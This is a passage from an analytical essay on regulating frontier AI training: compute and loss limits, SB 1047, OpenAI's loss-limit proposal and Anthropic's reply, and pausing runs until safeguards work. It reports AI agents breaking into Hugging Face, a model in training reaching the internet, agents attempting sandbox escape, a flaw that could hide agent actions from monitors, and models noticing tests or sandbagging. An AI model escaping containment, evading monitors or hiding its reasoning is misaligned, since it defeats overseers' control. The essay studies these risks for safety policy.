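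The example supports him as long as the harm from possessing the model is less than 51. Possession matters because the period of fastest learning is also a period when the developer has a dangerous model on its computers. His argument is strong for a model that would cause harm mainly through its customers, but much weaker for one that can act on its own or that a government wants to steal.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did little harm, so it doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that several years of mostly good results can't show what the next model will do.

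A developer can run a pilot as a middle option between full commitment and doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a pilot as a limited expense that lets a company learn before it decides whether to commit. Small trial runs serve as pilots for pretraining, and a small RL run serves as a pilot for a large one.

### Delay can be irreversible too

The land in Arrow and Fisher's example will still be there next year, but an AI developer that waits may permanently lose something, such as its lead over a less careful company. A medicine that arrives a year late can't help the people who died in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree and that a delay may gradually reduce the benefits or eliminate the opportunity altogether. Waiting is better only if one expects to decide better later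 or expects the action to become more beneficial.

Waiting also carries risk, because people keep using the models that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for a company that is approaching AI better than top human experts at nearly everything, and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. In Gan's model, the risk of operating the current AI model builds up every month, even during a pause. The risk of advancing to a stronger one depends on how far capability rises, so a pause stops it.

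Gan measures risk as hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). In his simplest case, each month of pause lowers the total by

m × A − w

- m is the proportion by which a month of safety research cuts all later hazard.
- A is the total hazard still ahead.
- w is the monthly hazard of the model already in use.

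At the start of his 18-month scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.0024, so a month of pause reduces the hazard by 0.117. A month of pause becomes less valuable as the company advances, because the current model grows more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. Its value turns negative just before month 16. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause at any time only adds risk.

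Gan took his inputs from judgments by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. They include a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a reader who thinks that figure is far too high will calculate a smaller benefit from pausing. The formula is useful mainly for identifying what two people would have to disagree about. Somebody who opposes a pause must believe that researchers would learn little in the extra months, that there isn't much danger ahead, or that today's models are already quite dangerous.

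*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that humanity should at least give itself the option to hold AI back in case stronger evidence of danger appears, and calls this "building the brakes". Most objections to delay don't apply to this, because preparing to stop doesn't itself delay AI's benefits.

### When nobody knows the probability

The example assumes that staff know q is 10%, but nobody can establish that figure the way an insurer establishes the risk of a car accident. *Global Environmental Risks* (1998) argues that the risk of a disease can be estimated from many past cases, but the probability of global climate change can't be known in this way because it is a unique event. Each frontier model is also new, although it resembles its predecessors more than the planet's climate resembles anything else.

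Suppose that staff can agree only that q is between 5% and 30%.

| Choice | Value if q is 5% | Value if q is 30% | Value if q averages 17.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train, then test at the end | 5.6 | −6.7 | −0.6 |
| Train, with the independent checkpoint test as well | 5.7 | −1.8 | 1.9 |

Training is clearly right at one end of the range and clearly wrong at the other, so the developer needs a rule for deciding without knowing the probability. If staff consider every value in the range equally likely, they can use the average, 17.5%. They would then skip the run if they had only the final tests, but go ahead if they also had the checkpoint test.

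A more cautious rule, called max-min, is to choose the option with the best worst case. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies it to irreversible decisions under total uncertainty and gets results broadly similar to those of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, though the quantities differ. In the example, following the rule means forgoing the run, because 0 is better than −1.8. A weakness of the rule is that only the top of the range affects the choice. If someone on the staff persuades the others to lower it from 30% to 20%, the run with both tests is worth 1.2 at worst, and following the rule means training.

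A third rule compares regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could turn out than the best one would have. With both tests, forgoing the run could bring a regret of 5.7 and training a regret of 1.8, so the developer should train. Without the checkpoint test, the regret could be 5.6 for forgoing and 6.7 for training, so the developer should narrowly prefer to forgo the run.

None of these rules is obviously the right one. Max-min makes more sense if the worst outcome is a catastrophe, and averaging makes more sense if the developer faces many similar decisions and can recover from the bad ones. A second, independent test narrows the range of outcomes under every rule, so the developer can improve its position without deciding which rule is correct.

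Learning more about q also helps. If all values between 5% and 30% are equally likely and only final tests are available, learning the exact value before training is worth about 1.3. The developer still wouldn't know whether this model was dangerous, but it could train when q was below 16% and decline otherwise.

Gan handles an unknown number differently, by asking which promises would hold for every value a regulator can't rule out. His unknown is how much protection safety research produces. In his scenario, no policy can both keep monthly risk below a set ceiling and finish within a year of the full-speed date unless research is at least 0.57 times as productive as his central estimate. Devoting all compute to safety for the first year, then repeating the original development path, meets both conditions only if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. The regulator then has to judge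 only whether productivity is above a minimum, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If it can't defend that minimum, it still has to give up one of the promises.

### Losses too large to average

A cost of 200 is only 20 times the benefit of a safe release, which looks much too small for a disaster that kills millions of people. If a dangerous release costs 10,000, training and testing is worth 8 − 1,029q, so the developer should train the model only if q is below about 0.8%. The decision then depends on telling a 0.5% chance from a 1% chance, which nobody can currently do for a model that doesn't exist yet.

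Extinction is harder still, because it would also prevent everything that might have come later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to remove a risk of extinction. Even for a risk of at most one in a million, the planner would give up a substantial share, particularly if it cared a lot about the future and AI brought rapid growth.

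If the loss from a disaster is infinite, expected value can't rank the choices. Any training run with even a slight chance of causing the disaster has an expected value of minus infinity, and so does forgoing the run if that has even a slight chance of letting somebody else cause the same disaster.

One alternative is to set a limit on the probability of disaster and compare benefits only among the choices that meet it. In the example, the chance that the developer trains and releases a dangerous model is 1% with final tests alone and 0.4% if the independent checkpoint test is added. A limit of 0.5% would therefore allow the run only with both tests. Somebody has to choose the limit, though, and the probability should also include the chance that a dangerous model is stolen, which these two figures leave out. A developer using this limit would also treat a 0.49% chance as acceptable and a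 0.51% chance as forbidden, whatever the benefits.

### The developer gains and others bear the harm

The calculations so far included everyone's gains and losses. A developer that counted only its own would get a different result, because it receives the revenue while most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on other people.

Suppose the developer pays for training and receives the full value of a safe release, but bears only a quarter of any harm. Training and testing is then worth 8 − 19q to the developer. It would train whenever q is below 42%, while society would want it to train only when q is below 16%. If the developer bears less than 5% of the harm and q is 10%, the tests are worth nothing to it, though no one else can run them. It would rather release the model untested, because the sales it loses through false alarms outweigh its share of the damage.

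A developer that thinks only of revenue might also forgo a run that society would want, because customers and researchers may gain more from a safe model than the developer earns. But banning one run usually just delays the public's benefits, since a similar model may follow, whereas a disaster is permanent.

Developers also know more than anyone else about their models. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, notes that laboratories are often in the best position to learn about a technology's harms, but have little incentive to report what they believe if they disagree with regulators about how far to develop it. A regulator therefore can't rely on a company's own estimate of q in the formula.

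Their 2026 paper proposes a rule that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. It forbids the company to go faster but lets it go slower, and updates the limit as it learns more. The company has a stronger incentive to scale up than society does, so if it holds back, it probably has a reason that society would share, such as bad results from its own tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across the ways a company might learn and the degrees to which its interests might differ from society's. Among policies with that guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, provided the number of technology levels is finite.

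The proof assumes that a technology is either good or bad and that one number describes how far it has scaled. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and how to enforce it. Under the rule, the regulator doesn't have to trust the company's forecast, but it still needs its own estimate of the danger to set the limit.

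## Limits on training set in advance by compute or loss

A regulator that can't estimate how dangerous a planned model will be can still limit something the developer knows before the training run, such as the amount of compute. Because the limit is a proxy for a capability that nobody can measure yet, it will sometimes stop a run that would have produced a harmless model or allow one that produces a dangerous model.

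Lowering a compute limit stops more dangerous training runs, but also more harmless ones. Suppose companies plan 100 runs, and 10 of them would produce dangerous models. A limit of 10²⁶ operations might stop 8 of the dangerous runs and 12 of the harmless ones. A limit of 10²⁵ might stop all 10 dangerous runs, but also 50 harmless ones. If any dangerous run uses less compute than a harmless one, no compute limit can stop all the dangerous runs without also stopping a harmless one. To catch more dangerous runs while stopping fewer harmless ones, the regulator has to find a quantity that is more closely related to danger than compute is.

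### Compute thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may still train the model but has to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The drafters reasoned that developers can know this before training ends because they must reserve computing power in advance. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should also estimate the training compute before a large pretraining run starts. They can calculate it from the chips and running time, as in the first section, or from the model's design and the amount of training text, similar to the 6 × N × D formula.

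The Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in compute estimates, which matters only near the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The example run in the first section, with 100,000 chips, would pass that threshold on its third day. But a 30% error could put a planned run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations over it, at about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The EU counts compute used for pretraining, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning, so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to RL. Under the Act, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it looks dangerous for other reasons. The Commission can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

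California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law applies once a company starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute, though most duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

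The American figure may already be too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many far less. If he counts operations the same way California does, most of a leading developer's models from that year fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model.

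A fixed compute limit also gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same loss. In two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would then be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10²⁶ today. Regulators could instead limit effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, but only the developer can measure how much its methods have improved. Regulators would lose the main benefit of counting operations, which is that anyone with the records can do it.

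For these reasons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that may need a closer look. The EU and California use it roughly that way. Wrongly flagging a harmless model then does less damage than it would under a ban, since the company has to do some extra paperwork and testing but can still train the model.

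### Proposals to ban large runs

Some people want governments to forbid training runs above a certain size. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed limiting training to 10²⁷ operations and also limiting how fast a system can compute when people use it. The same year, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, drafted an international agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision.

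These limits differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because people disagree about how much risk to accept and partly because no one can infer much about danger from compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the lower limit would have banned a model that people have used for years without a catastrophe. Supporters can reply that the limit has to be low enough to allow for better algorithms and later fine-tuning. The institute's draft also restricts research into better training methods, because otherwise the same limit would allow stronger models every year.

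### California's attempt to settle capability before training

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, came closer to regulating capability directly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others that could be expected to perform about as well. Including the second group was an early attempt to keep better algorithms from making the compute threshold obsolete.

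Under the first version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

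A developer could make the determination by showing that its model would be weaker than one that already qualified, or weaker than a smaller model that clearly lacked such capabilities. It then had to certify the basis for its conclusion to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury.

A developer that couldn't make the determination was still allowed to train, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and follow a written safety plan. It could not train if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it could test the model and make the determination.

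Critics objected that developers would have to swear to something nobody could know. The evidence in the earlier sections mostly supports this objection, at least for frontier models. Companies that publish their weights would also have to rule out dangers that other people might add by fine-tuning. Other critics complained that the clause about similar performance could eventually cover small companies, as better methods made strong models cheap.

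Supporters could answer that most developers would be training models weaker than an existing one and could rely on the comparison. Only a company at the frontier would have to predict new capabilities, and if it couldn't, it would just have to take precautions that a careful developer would probably take anyway.

Legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and later removed it. They also dropped the perjury provision and the new agency, and replaced the performance clause with a requirement that the training run cost more than $100 million. In the final bill, developers still needed security, a shutdown capability and a safety plan before training, but they no longer had to predict whether the model could cause critical harm. They assessed that after training, before using or releasing the model.

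Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection applies to compute thresholds rather than forecasts of capability, which legislators had already removed from the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but relies mainly on transparency.

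### Estimating the compute at which a model becomes dangerous

SB 1047 did not specify how a developer would rule out a capability in advance. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are still well behind the best ones, offers a method.

The company first picks benchmark scores that its models must stay below, some for general ability and others for risky subjects. One suggested test, ProtocolQA, asks about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% on it, and the company sets its limit well below that because a multiple-choice test is only a rough stand-in for the ability to make a weapon. The company then fits scaling laws to its own models' scores to estimate how much compute a model would need to exceed each limit. It gives these estimates to an outside auditor every three to six months.

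Here is how the calculation could look, with invented numbers. A company's models score 28% with 10²³ operations and 40% with 10²⁴, and its limit is 55%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, the next model can gain 15 points before reaching the limit, so the company should expect to reach it at

10²⁴ × 10^(15/12) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | Compute at which the model reaches 55% |
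|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 15 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

A plausible error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about three. Better post-training could change it more. If new techniques improve a model as much as five times the compute would, the middle estimate falls to 3.6 × 10²⁴, less than four times the compute used to train the company's existing model.

This works like a compute threshold, except that each company calculates its own and recalculates it when its methods improve. Like the Pythia forecasts, it is probably reliable only if the company has already trained a model with fairly similar compute to the one it wants to forecast.

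Once a company's models reach one of the limits, the company has to write what METR calls a pre-scaleup safety case before it trains a stronger version of its leading model. The case uses test results, scaling laws and records of what the model did to argue that the next step won't cross a dangerous threshold unless the necessary safeguards are in place. It also states how much extra compute the company believes is safe. An outside organisation has to approve the case, and the company can't continue development past the point the approved case allows. The company also has to repeat the full tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months.

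The first version of SB 1047 and METR's template both require a developer to make a claim about a model that doesn't exist yet. METR's template requires a much smaller claim, because it covers only a limited step beyond a model the company has just tested. It also lets an outside reviewer reject the argument before the training run, whereas under that version of the bill the developer would have certified its own conclusion. METR warns that the stricter part of its template may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models, for which forecasting is hardest.

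### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit on loss

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This approach doesn't require forecasting any particular capability. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. After the first limit, developers would agree on another and on what they had to achieve before crossing it.

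He chose loss partly because the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, while loss has remained useful for years. He also expects AI systems to find better pretraining methods themselves, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research will keep up. Loss would reflect that progress whether people or machines made it, but compute wouldn't, because a better method can lower the loss without using more operations. thezvi quotes a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks loss is a much better basis than compute alone for the same reason.

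A developer could reach the first limit soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published series and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A developer with a model at a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70, the top of the window where OpenAI expects new abilities, in under five months at the recent pace and in almost three years at the old one. The recent pace is estimated from less than a year of models, so the date is very uncertain.

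In Pachocki's post, OpenAI listed four weaknesses of using loss to set limits. Developers test on different text and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare, and loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. The other two, described earlier, are that loss misses progress outside pretraining and that nobody knows its floor. Small drops in loss matter more near the floor, so developers would have to set later limits closer and closer together, but it's hard to decide how close without knowing where the floor is.

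Differences between tokenisers may distort OpenAI's own series, and they also distort comparisons between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models are equally good, but the second splits the same text into 25% more tokens. If the first has a loss of 0.75 per token, the second has a loss of 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company and let the first continue with an equally capable model.

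Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. They are probably right that it's easy, since measuring loss per byte, as Microsoft suggested, largely fixes the problem. Everyone would also need to use the same test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside organisation could put together a shared test set fairly easily. The test set would have to stay secret, because a company that had it could train on it to lower its model's loss, or learn how to make the model do badly on it.

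### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper described earlier, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's loss curve. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan warned that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data.

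His main objection is that large RL runs improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have made both errors, stopping GPT-4.5 and allowing o3, the strongest of the four. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. The comparison is a little unfair to Pachocki, who also wanted limits based on "other measurements", but he didn't name them.

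Kaplan also thinks developers could easily get around the limit by changing training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It would give zero probability to some correct tokens, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

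A subtler version would also work. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives those tokens a probability of e^(−50), its average loss rises by about 0.05, for example from 0.70 to 0.75. A little fine-tuning would probably reverse the change. An auditor could easily notice this by looking at the loss on each token. Other methods, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, are harder to judge because a company might have good reasons for using them. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to recover abilities that a company may have hidden.

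A company could also evade a loss limit by stopping a run before the final stage, when shrinking the parameter updates lowers the loss. It could report a loss just above the limit and do the remaining training under the name of post-training. A workable rule would have to specify when developers measure the loss.

Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more RL, which he considers the riskier phase for alignment. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic says it has thousands of RL training environments and that there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Models built on larger pretrained bases also scored better on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan cautions that newer models are better at noticing tests, so the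 trend may be less encouraging than it looks.

Pachocki, of OpenAI, expects pretrained models with a lower loss to be harder to audit and more aware that they are being tested. Kaplan partly agrees, because a stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when asked to. He still thinks developers can catch specific misbehaviour, such as an escape from a test environment, if their monitoring models improve as fast as the models they monitor. A limit on loss therefore looks better if hidden reasoning is a bigger danger than faulty rewards.

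Kaplan would add measurements of how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitors, and how much they speed up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to develop the next one. Most of these measurements require a finished model, so they come too late to stop the run that produces it. They could prevent the next run if developers agreed not to start it until the last model met certain conditions.

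### What the proposal leaves open

Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. He gave the window of 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast, not as a proposed limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that he also didn't specify the milestone, how it would be measured, or who would verify it. He didn't explain whether developers could do unlimited post-training below the limit.

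The missing milestone is probably the worst of these gaps, because without it nobody knows when a company may continue. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone can currently get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will be able to soon. If he is right, developers would either keep to the limit indefinitely or weaken the condition.

So far no rival has agreed to a limit. Microsoft supports publishing losses and has promised to report its own on a shared test set. Meta's Alexandr Wang also appealed for urgent progress on safety and security around the same time, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, but his appeal doesn't commit Meta to anything. Sam Altman backed Pachocki. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than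 people a superintelligence could become, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Those limits would be even harder to apply before training, because nobody has a scale for measuring that difference.

Larsen and colleagues looked at a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They support it if a reasonable outside body decides disputes, but they prefer other ways of slowing down. Among other concerns, they worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and that capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend if somebody stole those algorithms or a company broke the agreement. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They also think that today's pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to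 produce an AI researcher better than any human, and that such a system could probably build smarter AIs despite the limit.

They still think the delay would be worthwhile, because it would give safety researchers time before any jump, and the jump might never come if developers raised the limit gradually. Stein-Perlman is less convinced. He would prefer caps on compute, because he wants to slow AI research as a whole rather than restrict single models.

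### Comparing the three kinds of rule

| Question | Limit on compute | Capability determined before training | Limit on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer predict the result before the run? | Yes, usually to within 30% | Poorly, especially for a model stronger than any before it | Fairly well, from small runs with the same recipe |
| Can regulators compare developers? | Yes, though equal compute doesn't mean equal ability | Only if developers use the same tests and equally good elicitation | Only with the same secret text, measured per byte |
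| Can an outsider check it? | Yes, from records of chips, running time and power | Only by judging the developer's argument | Yes, by testing the model and looking for manipulation |
| Does it account for post-training? | It counts the operations, but not how much they improve the model | Yes in principle, if the developer can forecast the gains | No |
| Does it account for better algorithms? | No, unless regulators lower the number | Yes in principle, if the forecast includes them | Yes for pretraining, no for RL |

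The capability determination is the right test, but a developer can't apply it reliably before the run. Compute and loss are easier to predict, but a limit on one can miss training that a limit on the other would catch. A company that finds a more efficient way to pretrain would stay under a compute limit but could hit a loss limit. A company that puts huge amounts of RL into an old pretrained model would stay within a loss limit but could exceed a compute limit, if it counts RL.

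Regulators could therefore use both limits and examine any run that crosses either one. They would miss fewer dangerous models than with one limit alone, but they would stop or delay more harmless ones, so the combination makes more sense as a trigger for closer examination than as a ban. Neither limit would catch a company that discovers a better RL method and uses a modest amount of compute to apply it to a model it has already pretrained.

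## Holding a run until safeguards are ready

Compute and loss are indirect measures of danger, and a limit on either one lets some dangerous models through. Before training, a developer can instead ask whether it could keep the model under control if it turned out to be dangerous. The developer then works out what control would require, such as a training environment that the model can't escape and security that prevents theft of the weights, and starts the run only when those safeguards work.

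The 2023 UK government paper advised companies to be prepared to pause development if they lacked the right safeguards. Most company policies that followed are weaker than the rule described here. METR describes the halting conditions in these policies as commitments to stop if a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards exist, so a developer can start the run without the safeguards.

### Why the forecast matters less

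In the earlier invented example, *q* is the chance that the planned model is dangerous, and training and testing it is worth 8 − 49*q*. Suppose the developer could hold the run for six weeks and install safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model, both before and after release. The wait lowers the value of a safe release from 10 to 9.5. A safe model is then worth 0.9 × 9.5 − 1 = 7.55 on average, and a dangerous one is worth −1 − 0.2 × 40 = −9.

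| Chance that the model is dangerous | Train now | Hold, with safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm | Hold, with safeguards that prevent 20% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 5% | 5.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 20% | −1.8 | 4.2 | −0.6 |
| 30% | −6.7 | 2.6 | −4.6 |

With the good safeguards, holding the run is better than training now if q is above about 1.4%, and the run is still worthwhile if q is below about 46%. Staff who disagree about whether q is 5% or 30% can therefore still agree to hold the run until the safeguards are ready and then train.

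The last column shows why the developer still needs a forecast. The same safeguards could prevent 80% of the harm from one model and 20% of the harm from a stronger one, because a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) may contain a model that can't find new software flaws but not one that can. The developer therefore has to decide how capable a model to prepare for.

### How dangerous a model to assume

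The high end of a forecast is a better guide here than the average. In the earlier forecasting example, the best single guess for the next model's time horizon was 34 hours, but under the same assumptions there is a one-in-twenty chance that it exceeds about 85 hours. A developer that wants its safeguards to be adequate 19 times out of 20 would have to prepare for a time horizon 2.5 times as long as the one it expects.

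According to Bloomberg, OpenAI decided in December 2025 to plan as though new models could pose a "High" risk in cybersecurity, and to rely on several layers of safeguards. This let staff prepare without waiting for a test to confirm the danger. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

But OpenAI had assumed too low a capability level. It requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so planning for High prepared it to restrict its customers but much less to contain a model in training. Eight months after the December statement, it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and it had to pause work while it rebuilt its research environments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching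 or reaching levels that it had only imagined then.

A simple convention would be to assume that each new model will land one threshold above the last. Under that convention, OpenAI would have planned for Critical from February. Anthropic started from a similar assumption in 2024, when it sketched safety arguments for a hypothetical model. It supposed that tests could not rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests and undermine monitoring.

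The assumption costs money even when it turns out to be wrong. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. And if staff assume a model could do anything, no safeguard will ever be good enough, so the rule becomes a ban.

### Two halts at OpenAI

OpenAI applied a version of this rule twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked workloads one at a time before letting them resume.

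| Date | Decision | Reason or evidence that OpenAI gave | Apparently not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Two-week pause in RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Time to harden and attack its own research environments and to extend monitoring | Results of those attacks |
| Announced 18 August | Largest planned RL run stays on hold | Smaller runs had to provide more evidence of alignment and test the safeguards | How much evidence would be enough |
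| 28 August | Largest run restarts | New safety and security requirements were in place | What the smaller runs had found |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models halt | A research model in training had reached the internet | Which model it was |
| 1 October | Training resumes, without internet access | AI agents had tried to break out, and staff had fixed the flaws they found | An independent check of the fixes |

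Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff affected by the August hold could not proceed until their runs met the new requirements, however long that took. A safeguards rule should work this way, but outsiders could judge the restart only if they knew the requirements in detail.

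OpenAI announced the restart on 1 September, four days after it happened. In the same post it published encouraging results for Astra, but the restarted run was meant for future versions, which the company didn't identify. Later that month it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. If that model came out of the restarted run, the evidence of alignment from the smaller runs hadn't been good enough. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted its largest one.

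The September incident tested the new monitoring. In August, OpenAI had set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes. After a top-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Assuming that the September alert had top priority, the software raised it 15 minutes before the deadline, but staff missed their own deadline by about two hours.

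NDTV dates this to 2 September and IT之家 to 20 September. The later date fits better with an 11-day halt that ended on 1 October.

The evidence behind the October restart was more specific than in August. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had kept some connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. When it set AI agents to attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. Apparently the environment OpenAI had judged ready on 28 August still had many ways out. OpenAI patched the flaws and cut off all internet access during frontier training, a rule simple enough for an outsider to check in principle.

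OpenAI explained all this publicly on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

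### Trial runs as evidence of good behaviour

OpenAI used smaller runs in August to test its safeguards and to learn how the model from the large run would behave. The runs could test the safeguards fairly well, because staff could check whether the sandbox held and whether the monitors raised alerts. They could provide much less evidence about the model's behavior.

One reason to hold a run until safeguards are ready is that a smaller trial can miss rare but serious misbehaviour. Suppose a model attempts 100,000 tasks in a trial without a serious breach. By a standard rule of thumb, staff can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 100,000. If the large run involves 10 million attempts, a rate just under that limit would produce about 300 breaches. To be 95% confident of expecting fewer than one, staff would need about 30 million clean attempts in the trial, three times as many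 as in the large run.

Staff therefore need safeguards that can cope with attempted breaches. If monitors catch 99% of attempts and the sandbox stops 90% of the rest, an average of 0.3 out of 300 attempts would succeed. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, but a model clever enough to fool the monitors may also be better at getting out of the sandbox.

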